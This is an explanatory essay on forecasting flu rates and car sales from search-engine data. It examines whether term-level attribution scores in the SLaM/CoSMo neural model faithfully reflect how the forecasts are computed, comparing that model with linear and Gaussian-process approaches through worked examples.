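# Do feature attributions over search terms faithfully explain neural forecasting models?

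## Forecasting from search data, and what it means to explain a forecast

Search-based forecasting estimates a real-world quantity, such as the share of patients with flu or the number of cars sold in a month, from what people type into a search engine. People tend to look up symptoms when they are ill and prices when they are about to buy. A search engine can count those searches within a day, while official statistics take weeks. Economists have used the method to forecast car sales, house prices and GDP. Epidemiologists have used it mainly for flu, where the record of successes and failures goes back to 2008.

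The early models were short equations over a few dozen search terms. Some newer ones are neural networks that draw on millions of terms at once, and researchers often call these networks interpretable because they can list the terms that matter most. Mulc and Steele (2024), in *Compressing Search with Language Models*, present such a network for flu rates and car sales, which combines a compression method (SLaM) with a constrained model (CoSMo). They conclude that their models, "despite being highly non-linear neural networks, offer interpretability". Such a list can name terms that hardly affect the network's output, or it can name the right terms for a network whose output depends on a coincidence. Telling these cases apart requires being clear about what goes into the model and what "explain" means.

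### Search logs, Google Trends and the official figures

An aggregated search log is a table of search terms and their counts. A term is the exact string a user entered, and its count is the number of times users entered it in a given period and region. The misspelling "flu symptons" is therefore a separate term from "flu symptoms", with its own count. Flu models usually divide each count by the total number of searches in the period, so that growth in the use of the search engine does not look like an epidemic.

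Google does not publish its raw search logs, and many outside researchers use Google Trends, a public service that offers a processed sample. According to Google's FAQ, the service divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and time, then rescales the results from 0 to 100. It also removes repeated searches by the same person, shows rare terms as 0, adds random noise to protect privacy, and excludes searches that Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews generate. The rescaling makes separate downloads hard to combine. Google (2025) announced an API that uses the same scale across requests and covers the past five years, and initially opened it to a limited group of testers.

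A term can show zero in Google Trends even when people searched for it, and a spike in a rare term may be noise. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a model's arithmetic can therefore credit part of a prediction to searches that nobody made.

Flu models usually estimate the ILI rate, the percentage of doctor visits by patients with influenza-like illness. In the United States, practices in the surveillance network ILINet count all the patients they see each week and how many of them have a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or sore throat. They submit both totals through a website, as the Pennsylvania Department of Health explains to its providers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal health agency, then processes and combines the reports. Yang, Santillana and Kou put the resulting delay at one to three weeks in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics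 using Google search data via ARGO*. Even then, each week's data are preliminary, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*.

A nowcast fills this gap by estimating the present value, such as this week's ILI rate, before the official figure appears, whereas a forecast in the strict sense concerns a future date. The boundary is not always clear. In *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty*, Morris, Hayes and colleagues count the days ahead from the last published ILI rate, which is about two weeks old, so some of their "seven days ahead" predictions use searches from the week after the date being predicted. They call this hindcasting and note that the field accepts it.

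ILI is also a category of symptoms, not a diagnosis. Until 2021–22, the CDC's definition left out patients whose illness had a known cause other than influenza. The agency has since dropped that exclusion, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, which lists COVID-19, the respiratory virus RSV and the common cold among the causes of ILI. A search term that looks like an error in a model of flu can therefore look reasonable in a model of the ILI rate.

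### Three ways of turning searches into inputs

A flu model has a few hundred weekly ILI rates to learn from, while the search log holds millions of distinct terms. If each term had its own adjustable weight, countless sets of weights would fit the past rates perfectly, and most would predict badly. So every model compresses the log first, and the method of compression determines what we can say about a single term. Mulc and Steele distinguish three methods.

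The simplest approach is to keep a short list of search terms and discard the rest. The model receives one number per accepted term, either its count or its share of all searches, and each term can have its own weight. An analyst can then see what "fever reducer" contributed to a forecast, but can't do the same for the terms that were discarded. Mulc and Steele put the share of terms that survive such filters at under 1%, and the filters remove many synonyms and misspellings.

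Counting by category keeps every term, but a classifier assigns each one to a category and the model receives only the total for each category. Mulc and Steele give the example of two car searches, "best new family SUV" and "New model Lamborghini Urus", which a classifier might well put together although the people searching probably want different things. If it does, one extra search of either kind changes the model's input by the same amount, so if a list ranks one above the other, the difference comes from outside the model.

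The newest method uses embeddings. A language model assigns each term *s* a fixed-length list of numbers *e(s)*, its embedding, and places terms with similar meanings close together. Multiply each term's embedding by its count *v(s)*, add up the results over all terms, and the outcome is the search embedding for the period:

γ = Σ *v(s)* · *e(s)*

Modellers usually rescale this vector to length one. Misspellings need no special treatment, since their embeddings tend to lie near those of the correct forms, and even a term that nobody entered during the training period has an embedding. But the model now receives only a summary of the searches, which is 512 numbers in Mulc and Steele's main experiments, and none of these numbers belongs to any one term. Quite different mixtures of searches can add up to the same numbers, and the model cannot then distinguish them. To say anything about one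 term, an analyst has to work back from the numbers to the terms, which can be done in more than one way.

### From Google Flu Trends to neural networks

Google launched Google Flu Trends, the first widely known system of this kind, in November 2008. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe how it worked. They tested each of the 50 million most common search terms in the United States separately for how well it tracked the CDC's rates of influenza-like illness (ILI) across nine regions. They then added up the searches for the 45 best-scoring terms and fitted a linear equation to the total. The procedure used no medical knowledge, yet all 45 terms appeared to concern flu-like illness. The top 100, however, included "high school basketball", and accuracy fell steeply when they added the 81st term, "oscar nominations",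 to the sum.

Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2017) describe the general problem in *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation*. Influenza is seasonal, so a search term that follows the same seasons will correlate with it even if the term has nothing to do with illness. More years of data help less than one might hope, because searches for unrelated terms such as "basketball" also rise every winter.

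Google Flu Trends missed the out-of-season pandemic of 2009, and in early 2013 its estimates were more than double the CDC's. Yang and colleagues calculated that its average error over the 2012–13 season was five times that of repeating the previous week's official figure. Google ended the public service in 2015.

In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015), Lampos, Miller and colleagues, some of whom worked on Flu Trends at Google, looked for the search terms responsible for the Flu Trends model's errors. They recomputed the model from original search data and measured each term's influence by comparing the estimates with and without it. Over the 21 weeks between December 2011 and April 2012, when the recomputed model erred most, "rsv" accounted on average for 24.5% of the signal, "flu symptoms" for 17.5%, and "benzonatate", a cough medicine, for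 6.2%. Lampos and colleagues consider both "rsv" and "benzonatate" unrelated to flu or ambiguous. The model added all its terms together first, so a surge in searches for any one of them directly raised the estimate.

Yang and colleagues responded with ARGO, a linear model that gives each search term its own weight and also uses past ILI rates. They refit it every week on the latest two years of data, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. From 2009 to 2015, ARGO's mean absolute error was 65% of the repeat-last-week rule's, against 183% for Google Flu Trends. The comparison slightly favours ARGO because Flu Trends did not use recent official figures, but a model with only the three latest rates still had about 93% of the rule's error. More important for explanation, ARGO kept only about 14 of 100 candidate terms in an average week, because many terms added nothing once the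 past rates were in the equation. A term's weight depends on what else the model contains, and a weight of zero does not show that the term is unrelated to flu.

Lampos and colleagues first used only search data. A linear model with one weight per term, fitted by a method called the Elastic Net, had an average percentage error of 11.9%, compared with 20.4% for Flu Trends. A Gaussian process, a flexible nonlinear form of regression, reduced the error to 10.8% when they applied it to ten clusters of related terms. They note that nonlinearity makes it harder to isolate the contribution of a single query. Neural networks make this even harder. Morris and colleagues feed term frequencies and past rates into networks, and Mulc and Steele make the inputs less readable by replacing the terms with a search embedding.

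### Why a linear model needs no separate explanation

A linear model over *n* search terms computes

*ŷ* = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *ŷ* is the prediction, each *v* is a count, each *w* is the weight of that term, and *b* is a constant. The product *wv* is the term's contribution. The contributions and the constant add up to the prediction with nothing left over, so a table of the products is the whole computation written out, and there is no gap between the model and the explanation in which an error could hide.

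The contributions add up to the prediction only on the scale on which the model is linear. Google Flu Trends and the Elastic Net of Lampos and colleagues are linear in log-odds, the logarithm of a proportion divided by one minus that proportion, so their contributions add up in log-odds, not in percentage points. The weights alone don't measure a term's contribution, because a rarely searched term with a large weight may move the prediction less than a common term with a small weight.

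An attribution is a number that an analyst assigns to an input to express how much it contributed to one prediction. The contribution is measured relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the feature's absence. In a linear model, a term with weight *w* and count *v* has attribution *w*(*v* − *v′*), where *v′* is its count in the baseline. The attributions of all terms add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline, a property called completeness.

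The choice of baseline can change how search terms rank. Suppose people search for "cough" equally often every week, and the term has a large positive weight. "Cough" may rank first against a baseline of no searches, but its attribution is zero against an average week. Both rankings are correct, since each explains the difference between this week and its own baseline. A model that uses the log-odds of each term's frequency can't take a baseline of exactly zero searches, because the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. The analyst has to substitute a small positive number, and the attributions will depend on which one they pick.

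These products are not available for a neural network. Suppose a network's estimate of the ILI rate stays at 1% if only searches for "fever" or only searches for "cough" rise, but jumps to 5% if both rise. This would be a reasonable rule, given the definition of ILI. In a week when both are up, there are four percentage points to explain, and undoing either rise removes all four. If each term gets credit for the effect of removing it, the attributions sum to eight points, and completeness fails. Giving each term two points restores completeness, but the network's arithmetic doesn't determine an even split, so anyone who adopts one has to defend it on other grounds. A trained network can contain interactions like this among hundreds of inputs at once, and an attribution method is in effect a rule for dividing them up.

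The linear model's advantage in explanation is limited. Many search terms rise and fall together, so the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. Lampos and colleagues point out that the Lasso, a common method for selecting terms, cannot pick the true model consistently under these conditions. Two linear models may predict almost equally well with quite different weights, even though each model's weights exactly explain its own forecasts.

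### Plausible and faithful explanations

When a model is less transparent than a linear one, an explanation of its prediction can differ from the computation that produced it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it represents the way the model reaches its prediction. Researchers on language models had often conflated the two. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because it leads people to trust the model on the basis of reasoning it did not use.

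Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted words would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model works. They also reject comparing explanations with answers that humans have marked as correct. In the flu case, that would mean scoring a list of search terms against a doctor's list of symptoms. But a model can be wrong, and a faithful explanation of a wrong model should disagree with the doctor.

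The remaining option is to test the explanation against the model's behaviour, but Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on assumptions researchers seldom state. Some tests rely on the assumption that two models with the same predictions use the same reasoning process, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Others rely on the assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. Ranking inputs by importance also requires assuming that they contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and the fever-and-cough network violates it, but researchers still rely on it when they remove the top-ranked inputs and check whether the prediction changes.

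Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because explanations lose information when they simplify. They propose judging the degree to which a method is faithful for a particular model and task, or in a particular region of the inputs. That standard seems right for search data, because a list of terms might be faithful enough in ordinary winter weeks but useless in the first weeks of a pandemic, when people search in ways that were absent from the model's training data.

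### Does the list look right, does it describe the model, does the model describe the world?

An explanation can be faithful to a model even if the model is poor. Any list of search terms therefore raises three separate questions: whether it is faithful to the model, whether it is plausible, and whether the model is any good. The flu literature has an instructive case for each.

Whether a list of search terms looks right depends on what its readers expect. Google Flu Trends failed even though its 45 terms looked right to the people who built it.

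Whether a list of influential searches describes a model depends on what the model computes. In eight weeks around the peak of the 2012–13 season, Lampos and colleagues' Gaussian process had an average error of 14.9%, less than half the Elastic Net's 31.9%. The cluster with the most influence on its estimates, at 62.3%, contained searches about the "nba injury report", and the cluster that was clearly about flu came second with 31.5%. The basketball cluster's large influence is probably a fair description of what the model was doing, even though almost anyone would reject that list on sight. The model adds up a separate function for each cluster, which makes the influence of a whole cluster much easier to isolate than that of a single term. The exact percentages still depend on what stands in for an absent cluster.

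Whether the model describes the world accurately depends on facts about flu. Lampos and colleagues observe that searches for basketball injuries are an excellent indicator of winter, and in a normal year winter is a good guide to flu. In a pandemic that started in spring, those searches would no longer be a good guide. Low error in one ordinary season doesn't rule out this kind of failure. An analyst who quietly dropped the basketball cluster from the printed list to make it more presentable would hide the weakness from the health officials who most need to know about it.

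Linear models also produce absurd lists of search terms, and their weights show exactly how each term affects the forecast. Lampos, Zou and Cox (2017), in *Enhancing Feature Selection Using Word Embeddings*, fitted a linear model to flu rates in England. The version for the 2014–15 season gave its largest positive weight to a search for a named individual. In an earlier season, a query about a celebrity had an estimated 47.52% impact on one week's over-prediction. Because the weights were faithful to the model, the researchers could see the problem and address it. They kept only the terms whose embeddings were close to a concept of "flu infection", defined by a handful of words such as "flu", "fever" and "hospital". The linear model's error fell by 12%, which was not statistically significant, while a Gaussian process's error fell by a significant 28.7%. Irrelevant terms are therefore often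 a sign of a worse model, though the basketball cluster shows that they can also appear in the better of two models.

The same work also contains a list with the opposite fault. Before fitting any model, Lampos, Zou and Cox ranked search terms by closeness to their flu concept, and "cold flu medicine", "flu aches" and "cold and flu" came near the top. This list would look like an excellent explanation of almost any flu forecaster, but the ranking used no forecasting model and no flu rates. As an explanation of the Gaussian process that relied on basketball, it would be badly wrong, yet far more plausible than the true account. Filtering by topic makes this problem harder to notice, because once an analyst has restricted the vocabulary to flu, even a randomly ordered list of its terms will be about flu.

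## A neural forecaster built on search terms

Mulc and Steele built their flu model on a filtered vocabulary of about two million search terms related to colds and flu. Their car-sales model uses more than ten million terms related to vehicles. Each model has two stages. SLaM (Search Language Model compression) reduces all the searches from a day or week to a list of 512 numbers, and CoSMo (the Constrained Search Model), a neural network, turns them into an estimate. Neither model receives past flu rates or past sales, so the forecasts depend on the searches and a few regional or calendar adjustments.

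### From a search log to a forecast

SLaM relies on an existing language model, the Multilingual Sentence Encoder, whose embeddings *e(s)* all have length one. Mulc and Steele do not adapt the embeddings to the forecasting task, so a term has the same 512 numbers whether the model estimates flu or car sales. SLaM then computes the search embedding γ, the count-weighted sum, and divides it by its own length:

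γ* = γ / ‖γ‖

This last step removes the amount of searching and keeps the mix. If every count doubles, γ doubles too, but γ* stays the same. The total number of searches, *V*, therefore has to enter the model separately:

*ŷ* = *V* · *P*(γ*) · *M*₁ · *M*₂ · …

*P* is the neural network, and its last step is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each *M* is a multiplier that the model learns for a region or a part of the calendar. In the car model, *P*(γ*) can naturally be read as a conversion rate, the fraction of searches that lead to a sale. If people in a region made a million car searches in a week and *P* was 0.02, the forecast would be 20,000 sales before any multipliers. This interpretation works less well for flu, because the ILI rate is a percentage of doctor visits, not a count of events that follow from searches.

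The constraint in CoSMo's name comes from this formula, in which volume can only scale the result up or down. An ordinary network could combine volume and mix in any way that fits the data. Region can enter the formula as an input to *P*, which lets *P* give different values for the same mix of searches in different states. It can also enter as a multiplier, which leaves *P* unchanged and corrects for differences such as how much people in a state use search engines.

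To keep more of the detail that the sum loses, Mulc and Steele recorded a histogram of the values across all searches for each of the 512 dimensions. With 100 bins per dimension, the network received 51,200 numbers instead of 512, and its error on flu rates rose from 5.5% to 6.9%. They suspect that the large number of inputs caused the increase.

### The linear model behind it

CoSMo's form comes from a linear model, which Mulc and Steele set out in an appendix. In it every search term has its own conversion rate:

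*ŷ* = Σ *v(s)* · *f*(*e(s)*), where *f*(*e(s)*) = ½(1 + α·*e(s)*)

Here α is a vector of 512 learned weights, and α·*e(s)* is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Both vectors have length one, so the dot product lies between −1 and 1, and *f* lies between 0 and 1, as a rate should. A term has a rate of 1 if its embedding points the same way as α, and 0 if it points the opposite way.

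As in any linear model, a term's contribution is a product, here its count times its rate. An analyst can find a term's rate by putting its embedding through *f*. The same 512 weights apply to all ten million terms, however rare.

Training it term by term would be very expensive. With ten million terms and a thousand days of data, Mulc and Steele estimate, 10,000 rounds of adjusting the weights would mean reading about 200 petabytes. But the sum can be rearranged so that the terms drop out:

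*ŷ* = ½ Σ *v(s)* + ½ Σ *v(s)* (α·*e(s)*) = ½(*V* + γ·α)

The model now needs only *V* and γ for each day. Both can be computed once, before training, and the search embeddings for a thousand days take about two megabytes.

Mulc and Steele write the rearranged model differently, as γ · ½(α + β), where β is a vector of 512 ones. This version is inexact because it replaces *V* with the sum of γ's entries, which need not equal *V*. Suppose there is a single search, embeddings have only two dimensions, and both *e(s)* and α are (0.6, 0.8). The original formula gives ½(1 + 1) = 1, the highest rate possible. The rearranged one gives ½(0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.8) = 1.2, so one search would produce 1.2 sales. The paper's April 2025 revision corrected the lengths of some vectors in this appendix but kept this error. The error should not affect the experiments, since CoSMo receives *V* as a separate factor.

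The correct version also makes the link to CoSMo easier to see, because it factors into volume times a rate, *V* · ½(1 + α·γ/*V*). CoSMo divides γ by its length instead of by *V*. This probably makes little difference to forecasts, since *NNN* (Mulc, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up about measuring the effects of advertising, found a correlation of .99967 between the length of γ and the number of searches. The larger change is that CoSMo replaces *f* with a nonlinear network, so the rate for a mix of searches no longer has to be the average of the terms' own rates.

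### How accurate the forecasts are

To forecast car sales, Mulc and Steele trained CoSMo on nearly two years of weekly data from 16 US regions and tested it on the following six months. The model used searches from two weeks before each week's sales. Summed to the national level, its forecasts accounted for 75% of the variance in weekly sales (R² = 0.75). Forecasts that used search counts by category as inputs accounted for 58%.

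At the monthly level, R² rose to 0.91, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value, was 3.03%. The sales figures come from vehicle registrations, which jump at the end of each month and quarter, and averaging over four weeks smooths out most of those jumps. Mulc and Steele compare the 0.91 with an R² of 0.79 for an earlier linear model by Hal Varian and Hyunyoung Choi that used past sales and Google Trends. The comparison is loose because the 0.79 was calculated on the same data used to fit the earlier model, which favours that model, but the 0.91 comes from only about six separate months.

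The flu experiment used national ILI rates. Mulc and Steele trained on data from 2019 to 2022, which included the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested on the 2022–23 flu season. They set aside a random 10% of the 2019–2022 days to choose settings, such as the number of layers, and trained each version five times from different random starting points. The chosen model had a MAPE of 5.5% and a correlation of .99 with the official rates. Most of its error came from overestimating the winter peak. Mulc and Steele also report a MAPE of 3.9%, but they picked that model by its error on the test season, so the figure is not a fair estimate of accuracy on new data.

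| Model | Uses past ILI rates? | Tested on | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSMo | No | 2022–23 | 5.5% |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 2022–23 | 7.3% |
| Logistic regression | No | 2022–23 | 24.9% |
| Gaussian process | No | 2008–13 | 9.4–14.6% |
| Elastic Net | No | 2008–13 | 9.8–15.1% |
| Google Flu Trends | No | 2008–13 | 9.5–33.1% |
| Gaussian process plus past rates | Yes | 2009–13 | 5.0–8.6% |

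The last four rows come from Lampos and colleagues and give each model's best and worst season. Mulc and Steele could not get data for the same years, so those rows cover different flu seasons, including the 2009 pandemic, as well as different models. Seasons vary a great deal in difficulty, and the error of Google Flu Trends more than tripled between its best and worst. A gap of four percentage points between CoSMo in 2022–23 and the Gaussian process in its best season is therefore weak evidence of which is better. It is still impressive that a model without past flu rates came close to the best models that had them.

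Only CoSMo, the ordinary network and logistic regression were evaluated on the same test. The large gap between logistic regression and the two networks suggests that nonlinearity helps a lot with this kind of input. The benefit of CoSMo's constraint is smaller, and it is less certain because the ordinary network's error had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across training runs.

Mulc and Steele also removed parts of the model to measure what each contributed. Without search volume, the national model's error rose from 5.5% to 12.4%, but its correlation with the official rates fell only from .993 to .990. The mix of searches was apparently enough to predict when flu would rise and fall, and volume mainly helped predict how high it would go. A list of terms ranked by *P* omits volume's contribution to the forecast, since *P* never receives the volume.

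In models of individual states, adding volume raised the error from 32% to 45% when the state was not an input, probably because a populous state produces more searches without having a higher percentage of ill patients. When *P* received the state as an input, volume made little difference, and the error stayed at about 25%. Even the best state models were much less accurate than the national one.

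### Scoring one search term at a time

To interpret the trained model, Mulc and Steele put each search term through *P* on its own and rank the results:

score(*s*) = *P*(*e(s)*)

The calculation is possible because a single term's embedding, like γ*, is a vector of 512 numbers with length one. It gives the rate the network would predict for a day on which people searched only for that term. The step comes from the linear model, where it returns a term's exact conversion rate, but it may not measure a term's contribution when *P* is a nonlinear network. If *P* also takes the region as an input, a term has a different score in every region.

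For the flu model, Mulc and Steele publish 15 example terms with a percentile for each, counted from the highest score. The ranks below assume that the percentiles cover all two million terms.

| Search term | Percentile | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| efluenza | 0.04 | 800 |
| summer flu ohio | 0.26 | 5,200 |
| flu vactination | 0.95 | 19,000 |
| flu & pneumonia | 1.74 | 35,000 |
| benzonate | 38.51 | 770,000 |
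| kansas vaccine locations | 86.79 | 1,736,000 |
| nasal spray toddlers | 95.48 | 1,910,000 |
| runny nose puffy eyes | 99.90 | 1,998,000 |

Much of the ranking looks sensible. "Efluenza" and "flu vactination" rank near the top despite being misspelled, which Mulc and Steele credit to the language model. But a runny nose with puffy eyes suggests an allergy more than flu, and neither symptom is part of the definition of ILI.

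However, of the fifteen published terms, the eight in the top 2% all contain the letters "flu", and the other seven don't. "Summer flu ohio" ranks very high even though people presumably search for it when flu is rare. Ranking terms by closeness to the word "flu", without any forecasting model, would probably give much the same result. Fifteen terms out of two million are too few to show whether the network has learned more than that, especially as Mulc and Steele don't explain how they chose them.

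Mulc and Steele single out benzonatate, the cough medicine that had contributed to Google Flu Trends' overestimates. They write that their model "learns to ignore the term without any human intervention". But their published list includes the term, misspelled as "benzonate", and ranks it above about 61% of all the terms. Its score could still be close to zero if scores fall steeply after the first few percent of terms, but the paper gives percentiles rather than scores, so readers can't check whether they do.

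Another of their results casts doubt on whether the network ignores "benzonate". They compared the search embeddings of two days in 2022 with clusters of similar search terms. The embedding for 15 November was closest to a cluster about flu, while the one for 15 July was closest to "cough suppressant", followed by "benzonate cough". If July is typical of summer, the network had many chances to learn that a mix of searches near "benzonate" goes with low flu rates. The term's low score could then reflect something the network learned from it, rather than show that the network ignored it.

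For the car model, Mulc and Steele present the scores as a map. They group all the car-related terms into clusters by their embeddings, select some of the clusters, and reduce the 512 dimensions to two with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together. They name the clusters by hand and shade each one by the average score of its terms. The cluster "Craigslist for sale", for example, contains more than 1,000 ways of searching for used cars on the classified-ads site Craigslist. The average isn't weighted by how often people search for each term, so a rare phrase can affect the shade as much as a very common one.

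The map contains better evidence than the flu list that the network adds something to the embeddings. The clusters "4runner" (a Toyota model) and "awd vs. 4wd" (two kinds of four-wheel drive) lie close together in the embedding space but have very different scores, which similarity of wording or topic alone would not explain. The map does not show whether the difference reflects how people buy cars or is an accident of fitting a network to two years of data.

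Mulc and Steele conclude that their models' interpretability "explains what terms are related to the variables of interest". Taken literally, this is about which terms relate to flu and car sales, not how the network reaches its forecasts. But they also describe a term's score as a proxy for its importance, which most readers will take to mean importance to the model. They report no test of whether the scores are faithful in that sense, such as removing high-scoring terms from the search log to see whether the forecast changes, or comparing the ranking with one from another method. Their evidence is that the examples make sense, which bears on plausibility rather than faithfulness. Their slides from October 2024 again use clusters of terms to illustrate how both models can be interpreted.

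They also don't report how stable the ranking is. When they replaced the Multilingual Sentence Encoder with two versions of another language model, sentence-T5, the flu error rose only from 5.5% to 6.5%, so three sets of embeddings supported similar forecasts. If the three networks also ranked the terms similarly, that would be some reason to trust the scores. If they didn't, an analyst would have to explain why one ranking deserved more trust than the others. The rankings could also be compared across the five training runs of a single model.

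### A revised score in the follow-up

*NNN* keeps CoSMo's formula for the link between searches and sales, and adds advertising data and a component that looks back over previous weeks. Mulc and colleagues also change the way they score a term. Instead of feeding in its embedding alone, they start from *A*, the average search embedding over all regions and weeks, and add a scaled copy of the term's embedding:

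input = *k* · *e(s)* + *A*

The factor *k* is about as large as the ordinary variation in the length of the search embeddings. The other inputs stay at their regional averages, and the score is the model's prediction of total sales. This tests what would happen in an average week with more searches of this kind, whereas the earlier scores tested what would happen if people searched for nothing but this term. Mulc and colleagues say they want the inputs to resemble the training data. The inputs behind the earlier scores did not, though the paper does not say those scores were wrong.

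Mulc and colleagues also checked the new scores against a known answer, which the 2024 work did not do. They simulated 130 weeks of sales in 100 regions and let the effectiveness of searches vary from week to week. Each week's embedding lay between two random vectors, one representing the best search and the other the worst. In one dataset, effectiveness ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the trained model gave clearly higher scores near the best vector than near the worst. In the other, effectiveness ranged only from 0.8 to 1.2, and the scores hardly differed. They suggest that the second dataset had too little variation for the model to learn from.

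The check is modest because it uses two made-up vectors instead of real search terms and reports only a pair of heat maps, with no measure of how well the scores recovered the truth. But the model's forecasts were about equally accurate in both datasets, with an R² of .96 in the first and .95 in the second on later weeks outside its training data. Accurate forecasts did not guarantee that the model could distinguish the best searches from the worst.

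## Why a search term's score need not be its contribution

Mulc and Steele compute a search term's score by feeding its embedding alone into the network *P*. CoSMo makes its forecasts by running *P* on the search embedding for the whole period, so the score, though an output of the same network, plays no part in any forecast. In the linear model, by contrast, a term's rate enters directly into the forecast.

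A term's score can differ from its contribution for two reasons. First, *P* is non-linear, so its output for a mix of searches is generally not the average of its outputs for the terms in the mix. Second, *P* has been fitted only to mixes of millions of searches, and those data don't determine its output for a single term.

### An example with two search terms

Suppose people search only for A and B, whose embeddings are *e*(A) = (1, 0) and *e*(B) = (0, 1). In week 1 they search for A 60 times and for B 40 times, and 6 sales follow. In week 2 the counts are 40 and 60, and 2 sales follow. The volume is 100 in both weeks, so to forecast the sales correctly without multipliers, *P* must be 0.06 in week 1 and 0.02 in week 2.

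SLaM rescales search embeddings to length one, so all possible embeddings lie on a quarter-circle. A week with only A sits at 0°, and a week with only B at 90°. Week 1 is at 33.7° and week 2 at 56.3°. Suppose *P* decreases linearly with the angle from week 1 to week 2. The data do not constrain *P* over the remaining 34° at either end, and the scores of A and B are the values of *P* at 0° and 90°.

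*P* might keep falling at the same rate towards B, and rising towards A, except that it stops at zero. (The logistic function never reaches zero, but it can come as close as we like.) It might stay flat outside the observed range. Or it might reverse direction, falling towards A and rising towards B.

| How *P* continues | Score of A | Score of B | Count × score, week 1 (forecast 6) | Count × score, week 2 (forecast 2) |
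|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, stopping at zero | 0.12 | 0 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Flat | 0.06 | 0.02 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Turning back | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

All three networks fit both weeks perfectly and give the same forecast for every mix of the two, so a test on similar weeks could not distinguish them. No network's scores add up to its forecasts. The turning-back network's scores rank B far above A, although within the observed range its forecast rises whenever searches for A replace searches for B.

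### Why the scores do not add up

For count times score to equal a term's contribution, the products would at least have to sum to the forecast:

*V* · *P*(γ*) = Σ *v(s)* · *P*(*e(s)*)

This holds if the forecast is linear in the counts. In CoSMo, the hidden layers, the logistic function and the division of γ by its length each break the linearity. We can see the effect of that division in the example if we let the straight line run below zero. B's score is then −0.04 and the products for week 1 sum to 5.6, still not 6, because the angle does not change in proportion to A's share of searches.

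More data would not solve this. Even if a week with only A and a week with only B had confirmed the scores of 0.12 and 0, the products for week 1 would still sum to 7.2, and the correct forecast would still be 6. The difference of 1.2 comes from how the terms combine, and, as with fever and cough, the network's arithmetic does not assign it to either term.

Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, measured how much this matters in models that resemble CoSMo. Their models receive a bag of items and predict one label for the whole bag. One of them, MI-Net, embeds each item, takes the average or maximum of the embeddings, and classifies the result. To find the items that mattered, the researchers tried feeding in each item on its own, which is how Mulc and Steele score search terms.

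In one dataset, each bag held images of handwritten digits. Bags with an 8 belonged to one class, bags with a 9 to another, and bags with both to a third. MI-Net classified 97% of bags correctly. But a bag holding only an 8 belongs to the first class, so scoring the 8 alone misses its role in the third. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, single-item scores reached 0.72, while a method that tries many subsets of each bag reached 0.95. That measure requires knowing which digits define each class, but the subset method also did better when the researchers removed items and tracked how the prediction changed. In two other datasets, where the items acted independently, scoring items alone worked at least as well as the subset method.

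Search terms could resemble either case. Mulc and Steele expect them to interact, and give this as a reason for using a neural network. If they are right, the scores are least reliable where the network improves on a linear model.

A linear model with one rate per term does not have this problem. Only one pair of rates, 0.14 for A and −0.06 for B, fits the two example weeks. For week 1 the products are 8.4 and −2.4, which sum to 6, and for week 2 they are 5.6 and −3.6, which sum to 2. The same rates also determine the forecast for a week with only A.

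A conversion rate cannot be negative. The linear model in Mulc and Steele's appendix keeps every rate between 0 and 1, so it could not fit both weeks exactly, but its products would still add up to its forecast.

### Single terms lie outside the training data

*P* can take a single term's embedding as input because it has the same length as a search embedding, but it may be very unlike the inputs in the training data. Similarly, a weather model fitted to stations in Scotland will accept the coordinates of a point in the Pacific.

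Averaging pulls search embeddings towards the middle of the vocabulary. On any one day people search for symptoms, vaccines, medicines and clinics, whose embeddings point in different directions, and the sum points somewhere between them. The next day's sum will be similar unless the proportions change a lot. Mulc and Steele find that a cluster they call "sore throat flu" is among the five nearest to both the summer and winter days they compare. This only hints that the days' embeddings are similar, because they give the order of the clusters but not the distances.

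Training inputs are also few compared with the number of terms. The car model has about 100 weeks of data in each of 16 regions, or roughly 1,600 inputs. It learns a function of 512 numbers from these inputs, then uses that function to score more than ten million terms.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on data like the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they illustrate this with a simulated epidemic that has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period *D*. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so the early data determine only this difference, and many pairs of β and *D* fit equally well. Two such pairs can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returns a pair that depends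 on its starting value of *D*, which is arbitrary. Similarly, a network's random starting weights could determine which row of the table it ends up in.

Research on how networks extrapolate narrows the possibilities only a little. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, a common type that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks become linear as inputs move away from the origin, and in experiments this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. But search embeddings all have the same length, so a single term differs from a week's mix in direction, not in distance from the origin.

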